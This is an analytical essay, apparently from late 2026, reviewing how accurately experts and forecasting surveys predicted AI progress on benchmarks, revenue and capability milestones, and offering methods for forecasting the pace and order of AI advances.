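| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
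| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film like those at festivals | Possible by December |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

Cotra judged mathematics to be well ahead of her predictions, both kinds of game task somewhat ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. In July, several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, where every model had failed the hardest problem a year earlier. AI agents had also produced formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions. She first thought this settled the prediction about a journal paper, but several people replied that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. The same doubt applies to the survey milestone about publishable theorems, which also requires AI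 to choose the theorems and to succeed routinely.

In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished a Pokémon game after about 112,000 actions over several months. In June, the company's newer model Fable finished another in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from how long a child would take.

Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. The table alone is weaker evidence of faster progress. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, and by mid-August there were two definite successes, one probable and two unclear. The differences between fields are more interesting, but each field had only two tasks, and she later thought she had set the two video tasks too close together in difficulty. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. For example, a wedding planner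 spends much of her time finding out what the couple wants, and a precisely worded test removes some of that work.

### What could explain the order?

Several explanations of the order are plausible, and each of them fails on some of the cases above.

| Explanation | Explains | Fails on |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters tasks with plenty of text to learn from | Early essays, early Python | Late bestseller, late wedding planning |
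| AI masters tasks whose results a program can check | Early Python, early contest mathematics | Early essays, late Angry Birds |
| AI masters tasks it can practise in a cheap simulation | Early poker | Early essays, late Angry Birds |
| Physical action holds AI back | Late laundry folding | Late wedding planning, late bestseller |
| AI masters tasks where mistakes cost little | Early essays, late wedding planning | Early mathematics, late laundry folding |

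The amount of text available best explains the surprises of 2021 to 2023. The internet contains an enormous number of essays, answers and programs, and the survey respondents underestimated how much a model could learn from them. Published novels are plentiful too, but no language model is known to have written a bestseller. A model can learn what an ordinary novel is like by imitation, but a bestseller has to stand out from thousands of competent books. Frey and Osborne's idea that creativity is a bottleneck therefore seems right about exceptional creative work, which AI has been slow to produce, but wrong about ordinary creative work, which it produced early.

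Automatic checking became more important once developers trained models with reinforcement learning, as they did for coding agents. This helps explain why AI was so much further ahead in mathematics than in wedding planning in 2026. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof within minutes, while a couple may not know whether they like their seating plan until the wedding day. However, AI could already write good history essays in 2023, when no program could reliably grade them. Automatic checking therefore explains the order in which capabilities arrived over the last two years much better than it explains the order in earlier years.

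Game milestones came early where a computer could play millions of practice rounds, as in poker and Go. The surveys' harder game milestones removed most of this advantage by limiting practice. AI had to beat Atari novices after 20 minutes of play, or beat the best Go players after no more practice games than a human gets. Cotra set a similar condition by ruling out special training for Pokémon and Slay the Spire 2, so those tasks measure how quickly a general model learns something new.

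These explanations don't fit Angry Birds, which is easy to simulate, has an automatic score and involves no physical actions or harm from a bad shot. Experts in both 2016 and 2022 expected AI to reach this milestone first, but the best humans were still ahead in June 2023. The most likely reason is a lack of effort, since a laboratory had much more to gain from beating the world champion at Go than from winning a small annual Angry Birds competition. To avoid this problem, the surveys asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to. But graders can usually see only what laboratories have done, so some of the overdue milestones may have been feasible for years.

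The need for physical action is the simplest explanation and the closest to Moravec's. It fits laundry folding, and it would fit household wiring if that turns out to be late too. Robots have folded clothes in public demonstrations since at least 2024, but that is much easier than matching a shop worker's speed on whatever a customer leaves on the counter. Robots also lack training data comparable to the internet's supply of text, and each practice attempt takes time on a physical machine. The late arrival of laundry folding is therefore consistent with three explanations, and this case alone can't show which matters most. Physical action also can't explain any of the differences between tasks that people do at a desk, such as wedding planning, which is mostly emails, phone calls and payments.

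Cotra expects weak reliability and judgment to be the main obstacles to AI planning a wedding, which fits the idea that AI is late where mistakes do serious harm. A venue booked for the wrong weekend is harder to fix than a bad draft. Mathematics fits too, even though a single false step ruins a proof, if what matters is the harm done by mistakes that nobody catches. An AI system can produce a hundred wrong proofs with little harm if a checker rejects them all, so tolerance of error and automatic checking are partly the same explanation. Laundry remains an exception, since a badly folded shirt does no harm and anyone can see that it needs folding again.

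Two explanations together cover most of the cases. AI was early where it could learn from a large body of text or from plentiful practice with a reliable score, and late where it had neither. It had the practice for poker, the text for essays, and both for programming. It had neither for folding laundry, and for wedding planning it had plenty of text about weddings but few records of the messages, phone calls and changes of plan involved in organising one. Writing a bestselling novel fits only if it takes more than imitation, and Angry Birds doesn't fit at all. This account also has the benefit of hindsight. Somebody who knew both explanations in 2016 would still have had to guess that text from the internet would teach a model to program, which the surveyed experts missed.

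## Have forecasts improved since 2022?

People who follow AI closely have become much better at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. They have done worse at predicting revenue, and broader panels of experts still tend to underestimate AI progress. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were already close, but they covered only two benchmarks, so a larger survey for 2025 is a better test.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

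Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the next year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so the starting scores below include o3's results where available.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
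| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
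| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On METR's RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code the AI starts with, and 1 matches a standard set by human experts.

In 2021, the Hypermind crowd expected 13% of the improvement that occurred on MATH in the first year. The AI Digest respondents expected about 95% of the improvement on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified they overestimated the improvement, expecting 177% of what occurred.

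The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI reported that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and around 10% too high among those who answered after. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined median.

Some respondents underestimated Cybench because they thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which might attract scrutiny. Others said the benchmark was hard but did not extend its past trend. On SWE-bench Verified, several forecasters reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. But only 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested, so a score of 88% would have required one model to solve about as many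 problems as all of those models combined.

About two in five respondents also gave 80% intervals. Between 70% and 87% of these contained the result, depending on the benchmark, with an average of 81% across the five benchmarks. This is much better than in 2021, when the results on both language benchmarks were above the crowd's 90% intervals. It is still weak evidence of good calibration, because all the intervals for a given benchmark were checked against the same result.

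### What the survey's sample can show

The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

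The survey therefore shows that one well-informed group could forecast one year of benchmark progress fairly well. It can't show that AI researchers in general had improved, since different people answered in 2021. The task may also have been easier, because respondents could start from several recent scores on most of the benchmarks, and no single jump in 2025 was as large as Minerva's.

These forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet they predicted only about half of the revenue the companies earned. Part of the error came from their starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was outdated because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the updated figure. The outdated figure therefore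 explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error, and faster growth than expected explains the rest.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. Many respondents had doubted that a model could invent a new weapons threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but they overlooked the possibility that a model could give substantial help to people with only basic training.

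AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated the exercise. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work). The questions cover the whole of 2026, so they can't be fully scored until the year ends.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts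 came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

AI has already surpassed several of the panel's forecasts. Some of the outcomes below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
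| Best score on the same test by the end of 2030 | 33% (experts) | Reached at the same time |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3 hours (public) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost immediately reached the level that experts had forecast for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from such results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

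That conclusion is reasonable, but this benchmark is weak evidence for it. As a reader pointed out, the relevant set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

The time-horizon question is better evidence. The organisers gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts gave a 50% chance that an AI system would reach 8 hours by 2030, while superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Reaching 8 hours now takes only 1.4 more doublings, which would happen by early 2027 even at seven months per doubling. The experts' forecast could still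 be right, but only if progress at 80% reliability slows sharply.

The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems with a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd thinks it is probably correct but notes that mathematicians haven't formally validated it, which could take years. He had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

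Todd is also assessing his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that others were too cautious. He does report his own errors. For example, he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 94% by that September. He ranks AI experts above superforecasters and the public, and finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The ranking doesn't hold on every question, since superforecasters expected faster progress on the time horizon than experts did.

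The panel has raised its expectations. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small given how quickly AI passed the panel's benchmark forecasts.

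### AI 2027 as a case of expecting too much

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. The group graded its own scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. For example, if a milestone predicted to take 12 months takes 16, progress is moving at 75% of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project's first result, about 65% for 2025, was an average over categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which the project considered less important than AI's capabilities. The project also had to choose which forecast of time horizons to grade. Progress was at 66% of the pace on its original graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

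In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the scenario in August 2026 and put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in the list of predictions. They dropped those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and those about computing power in late 2025.

*AI 2027* underestimated AI revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. Its worst quantitative error was overestimating public concern about AI, as the AI Digest respondents also had. It also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. This apparently didn't happen, as the authors say they would probably have heard about it.

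The scenario follows the course of events its authors thought most likely, but some of them expected the milestones to take longer on average, because a milestone can be late by much more than it can be early. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, while Lifland's median forecast was 2030. A score below 100% therefore does not mean that their considered forecasts were too fast by the same amount. The grading suggests that very fast forecasts can fail too, but it also shows that the scenario's errors were smaller than those of most panels that expected slow progress.

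### How long hard benchmarks last

Researchers have responded to rapid progress by building much harder tests, but models soon did well on these too. FrontierMath has several hundred problems, roughly a quarter at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Models solved 2% of them when Epoch AI released the test in late 2024, 40.7% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI also reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier that month.

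Simple trends would have given very different forecasts for 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve, on which steady gains in capability raise the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), by equal steps, where p is the score. Extending the progress of 2025 by another year gives these results.

| Score taken for the start of 2025 | Score at the end of 2025 | Projected score at the end of 2026 |
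|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 40.7% | 96% |
| 24% (after o3) | 40.7% | 60% |

The larger projection was much closer, but a forecaster could easily have dismissed the jump from 2% to 24% as a one-time gain. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He had also placed many of his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued.

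The starting figure of 24% was uncertain because it came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. Models can also sometimes guess a correct answer from an informal argument without proving it. FrontierMath therefore became too easy to be useful for comparing the best models before AI could do everything that research mathematicians do. Astra scored 3% on the unsolved conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which shows how much harder a test can be when nobody knows the answers.

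Changes to a benchmark make its lifetime harder to measure. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and have rewritten about a tenth of the instructions since. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Scores from early and late 2025 are not strictly comparable, so the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% may overstate or understate the real improvement. The RE-Bench result in the AI Digest survey has a similar problem because it covers only five of the seven tasks. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its questions, which helps prevent models from learning the answers but makes trends harder to follow.

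### Do high scores make AI useful?

People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores imply, which limits what accurate forecasts of them can settle. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects human-level AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Epoch AI says they disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it by then, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Benchmark results for 2025 therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's longer-range views.

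Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs applies to other tests. RE-Bench tasks concern AI research, but they don't include coordinating many jobs at once or working with millions of lines of code. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive at the rate optimists expect, but more useful only at the rate sceptics expect. Naam thinks that forecasters relied on tests because they had no data from inside companies, and that they should now use the figures from OpenAI and Google instead.

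Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Customers increased their spending on the leading laboratories by almost five times in 2025, and they presumably got some value from it. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers, and spending on AI can rise long before the customers' own firms produce much more. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

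Measurements of uplift, which try to observe AI's effect on work directly, disagree widely. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study found AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 times. They may well have overestimated, since the programmers in METR's first trial also believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

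Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it four times as fast. Work that took 100 days would then take 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 days, making the team 1.6 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to run can limit the gain further.

### When forecasters now expect transformative AI

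The AI Futures Project now builds its timelines mainly on uplift. Its August update forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a simple version of the model, the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a fixed rate:

months = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates of 2, 20 and 5 give a wait of 21 months, or about May 2028. The result is sensitive to the present uplift.

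| Present uplift | Basis | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of METR's later estimates | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

The forecasters were encouraged that this method, revenue trends and time horizons all gave similar dates. They acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced their choice of inputs, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

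In November, METR published a study that changed their forecasts considerably. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in earlier years (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI.

In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the same group had judged that reality was behind the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

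The new evidence has important gaps. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting data, including the analysis of what might hold progress back, and said that publishing it would help competitors. METR measured progress with scores on well-specified tests, the kind of evidence that Naam distrusts. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

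Other people who take the METR study seriously are less certain about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks people who sharply changed their minds had not taken earlier signs seriously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

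The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. When the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 is included, the date by which the experts see a 50% chance moves to roughly the late 2050s.

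Under the panel's definition, an AI system must be commercially available and outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A superhuman AI researcher inside one laboratory would not meet this definition. Unlike the panel's question, the AI Futures forecasts assume that no government or company deliberately slows development.

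The wording of questions may also have affected the panel's answers. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that panellists had probably misread another question because it was long and complicated, and recommended asking directly how likely a given level of progress was. The organisers changed how they described the question but said their main findings still stood. The question about artificial general intelligence also requires people to predict what the panel will believe, which may lag behind what AI can do.

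These differences are too small to account for a gap of more than twenty years. The AI Futures forecasters expect AIs that do AI research to speed up their own improvement. They therefore expect AI that dominates human experts at nearly all mental work to follow within a few years at most. Anyone who accepts that feedback loop should find 2050 very late. Someone who thinks that experiments, scarce data or the messiness of real jobs will keep slowing progress can accept rapid gains on tests and still expect a long wait for such AI.

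The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI overtook the panel's near-term forecasts within months, and the panel's spring answers predate the METR study. By the end of 2027, readers will be able to check whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived, but they cannot test the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence for decades unless it arrives early.

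## What should a forecaster do differently?

One way to test advice about forecasting is to apply it to an old question, using only what people knew at the time. The MATH question of 2021 is a good choice because the crowd's forecast for the first year was so far off.

### The MATH question again

In September 2021, a forecaster knew that the best score on the benchmark was 6.9% and that only a few versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had published results. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, had written that larger models were automatically solving most other text tasks but not this one, and that progress would probably need new algorithms. More encouragingly, models got up to 15% of the easiest problems right, as *Mind meets machine* (2023) recounts, and could write coherent, relevant solutions even when the answer was wrong.

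Her best outside evidence was the record of earlier benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, the missing-word test. The usual account, that its best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, is roughly right. But Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, got the 7.3% by picking a random capitalised word from the passage, which sometimes works because nearly half of the missing words are names. None of their language models reached 1%.

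Four months later, *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reported 49% with a program that chose its answer from the words in the passage instead of from its whole vocabulary. Progress then slowed. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (Cheng and Erk, 2019) lists best scores of 59% in 2018 and 63% in 2019, against an estimated 86% for people.

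Much of LAMBADA's jump, like much of Minerva's, came from a change of method. But LAMBADA's jump was easier to achieve because the first scores were low by design. Paperno and colleagues had removed a passage if any of a set of simple language models gave its last word even a slight probability. MATH's problems came from school competitions and weren't filtered this way.

The forecaster could have turned all this into probabilities in two steps, starting with the chance that anyone would publish a much stronger language model by June 2022. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, lists the language models that had set records across many tasks. Three of them (GPT-2, GPT-3 and UnifiedQA) appeared in the 33 months before the contest closed. At that rate, she would have expected 0.82 more in the remaining nine months. If releases are independent, the chance of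 none is e^(−0.82), or 44%.

Without a new model, a forecaster might expect a score between 7% and 12%. She has little idea what a new model would score, so she divides the other 56% of her probability equally among four ranges.

| Best MATH score in June 2022 | No new model | New model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–15% | 44% | 14% | 58% |
| 15–30% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 30–50% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
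| Above 50% | 0% | 14% | 14% |

The forecaster's median is about 12%, close to the crowd's 12.7%, but the actual result of 50.3% is at about her 86th percentile, inside her 90% interval. She could have avoided the worst of the error by allowing for more uncertainty about unusual outcomes, without raising her estimate of typical progress.

The equal division is a guess. If she had given a new model only a one-in-ten chance of passing 50%, the total for that range would be 5.6%, and the result would have fallen just inside her interval.

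The exercise also looks easier in hindsight than it was, because anyone redoing the forecast now knows to worry about high scores and knows which old benchmark to cite. The first step was not very accurate either. Her method gave only a 5% chance of three or more record-setting models in those nine months, and three appeared (Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM). If she had treated the benchmark of attacked images the same way, she would have put probability on high scores that models never came close to reaching.

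### What a wide tail costs

The logarithmic scoring rule shows when a wide tail is worth having. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a large jump and is thinking of raising it to 10%, taking the extra 9 points proportionally from all the other outcomes. If the jump happens, her score improves by

ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30

If it doesn't, her score falls by

ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095

The forecaster breaks even when the true chance q is about 4%, the solution to 2.30q = 0.095(1 − q). With the Brier score, she breaks even at 5.5%.

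So the wider tail raises the forecaster's expected score if such jumps happen on more than about one question in 25. Over 50 questions, she would gain 2.4 points if there were three jumps and lose 2.4 if there were only one.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often benchmark scores jump, but the largest gains tend to come early. A forecaster can therefore reasonably assign a probability of 10% or more to a large jump on a benchmark that few teams have tried, but that is harder to justify for one that laboratories have been working on for years.

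### Trends and crowds

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than extending a trend, which takes almost no effort, or predicting no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well.

Most of those questions were not about AI, and the simple rules would have done badly on MATH. A no-change forecast for June 2022 would have been 6.9%, worse than the crowd's. There was no trend to extend, because all the published scores had appeared at the same time.

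A year later there was a trend to extrapolate. Steinhardt calculated that the best MATH score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. He guessed that progress would slow to 60% of that rate, as it often does after a first jump, so he forecast 71%. The actual score was 69.6%. This is a good reason to start from the trend and then ask what might change it, though his guess of 60% could easily have been wrong.

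Combining forecasts has better support. The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a large gain for little work. Weak evidence suggests the median also beat the no-change rule, but it did not clearly beat the trend.

Taking a median reduces the errors that differ from person to person but not the errors that everyone shares. Suppose 100 people forecast a score, and each is wrong by about 10 points for different reasons. The median reduces this error to little more than 1 point. But if they all also overlook a new method that adds 20 points to the score, the median will still be about 20 points too low. The crowd probably made this kind of shared error in 2021.

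A median can also hide a well-informed minority. If 20 forecasters in 100 give a jump a 40% chance and the other 80 give it 1%, the median is 1% but the average is 8.8%. By the calculation above, that difference matters a lot if the jump happens. But in a group of ten, one careless answer of 90% adds about 9 points to the average. For a new benchmark, it is worth looking at both and asking the minority for its reasons.

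### Adding up known improvements

Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 relied on more than trends. In a one-hour meeting, his research group listed known improvements that nobody had yet combined in one system. For MATH, he gave these rough estimates.

| Improvement on Minerva | Likely gain in points |
|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among many attempts | 8, at most 25 |
| Further training on more mathematical text | 5 |
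| A better-trained base model | 4 |
| Better prompting for step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | 2 |

The upper limit of 25 points has a good basis, because Minerva could already solve many problems that it was getting wrong. When the 62-billion-parameter version made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct and properly reasoned for at least 68% of problems, but majority voting produced the right answer for only 43%.

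The estimates add up to between 22 and 24 points. Steinhardt expected a gain of about 21 points if a large laboratory tried, and put a 12% chance on no significant progress. After also considering the trend and the Metaculus forecast, he settled on a median of 73%.

That was close to the result, partly because his mistakes cancelled out. A year later, he reviewed his reasoning and found that the record-setting version of GPT-4 had been trained on only 1.5 billion tokens of additional mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Researchers had found a better way to choose among a model's attempts, which added about 10 points, but the contest's rules excluded it because of the data it was trained on. He had also forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more text.

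For MMLU, the same approach needed only one line of arithmetic. Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects, and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects are a third of the test, so a model with the strengths of both would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

This would raise the record from 67.5% to 74.2%. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in October 2022. The Hypermind crowd forecast a lower score, but could have done this calculation in a few minutes.

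The method has three weaknesses. Two improvements may fix the same mistakes, so their gains don't always add up. Somebody also has to combine them, and Steinhardt gave only about a 65% chance that this would happen for Minerva and Chinchilla, which belonged to different laboratories. Most importantly, a list of known improvements leaves out those that researchers haven't published yet. By Steinhardt's account, step-by-step prompting took off with PaLM in April 2022, too late for a forecast made the previous September.

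### Varying the least-studied input

A forecaster who uses a model with several inputs should vary the one that has had the least attention and see how the forecast changes. In Cotra's biological anchors model that input was algorithmic progress, which turned out to be her largest error. She could not have known the right value in 2020, but trying a few faster rates would have shown her that the date depended heavily on a number taken mainly from image classifiers, and that another week of work might be better spent on that number than on the brain estimates.

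This practice doesn't tell a forecaster which value to believe. Hadshar put inputs based on the tournament superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept her brain-based estimates of the compute requirement. The chance that a developer could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from Cotra's 47% to about 20%. The superforecasters' inputs implied slower growth, while the later measurements pointed to faster growth. The exercise was still useful because it showed that forecasts could differ by that much even with the same estimates of the compute requirement.

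### How to forecast order

To forecast which capability will come first, a forecaster should start by listing what each task needs. Someone in 2022 could have done this to predict whether AI would handle a household insurance claim before it could load a dishwasher.

A forecaster can predict whether AI will first handle a home insurance claim or load a dishwasher by listing the skills each task needs and checking which ones existing training covers. To handle the claim, a system has to read the policy, look at photographs of a wet ceiling, ask the householder for missing receipts, fill in forms on the insurer's website and recognise when to hand over to a person. Training on internet text already covers most of the reading and much of the conversation, and other models can describe photographs, but systems still can't use the website or recognise when to hand over. To load the dishwasher,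 a system has to recognise dirty dishes, pick up wet objects of many shapes without breaking them, and fit them into a rack. General training helps it recognise a plate but hardly helps it grip one, and every practice attempt takes time on a real robot. The forecaster should therefore expect AI to handle the insurance claim first, with perhaps 80% confidence.

The needs of a task are a better starting point for a forecast than existing products. A forecaster who asked in 2022 when "insurance AI" would be good enough would probably have reached a worse answer. Document readers, chatbots and image recognisers were mostly separate products then, so the question would have led her to look at how much insurers were spending on each. But a general model could take over several of these jobs at once without any insurer planning it.

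The forecast also depends on whether the missing abilities are likely to arrive together. If a task needs three more abilities and each has a 70% chance of arriving by 2028, the chance of having all three by then is 34% if they arrive independently. If one improvement in general models would supply them all, the chance is close to 70%. Forecasters who multiply the separate probabilities will therefore tend to predict dates that are too late for complicated office tasks.

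Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the best evidence for this kind of reasoning, but it is only one success, and the method would have failed on Angry Birds.

If forecasters stated order directly, for example as a 70% chance that AI does one task before another, more evidence would be easy to collect. Such a prediction can be scored even if AI does both tasks ten years later than expected, so it separates errors about order from errors about pace. The 32 milestones in the 2016 survey would give 496 such pairs, although many would depend on the same few advances.

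### Overconfidence and overcorrection

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, many of them as 90% intervals, on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. He had noticed that many people were very confident about where AI was going, and he thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier. His follow-up, *AI forecasting retrospective*, is subtitled "you're (probably) over-confident".

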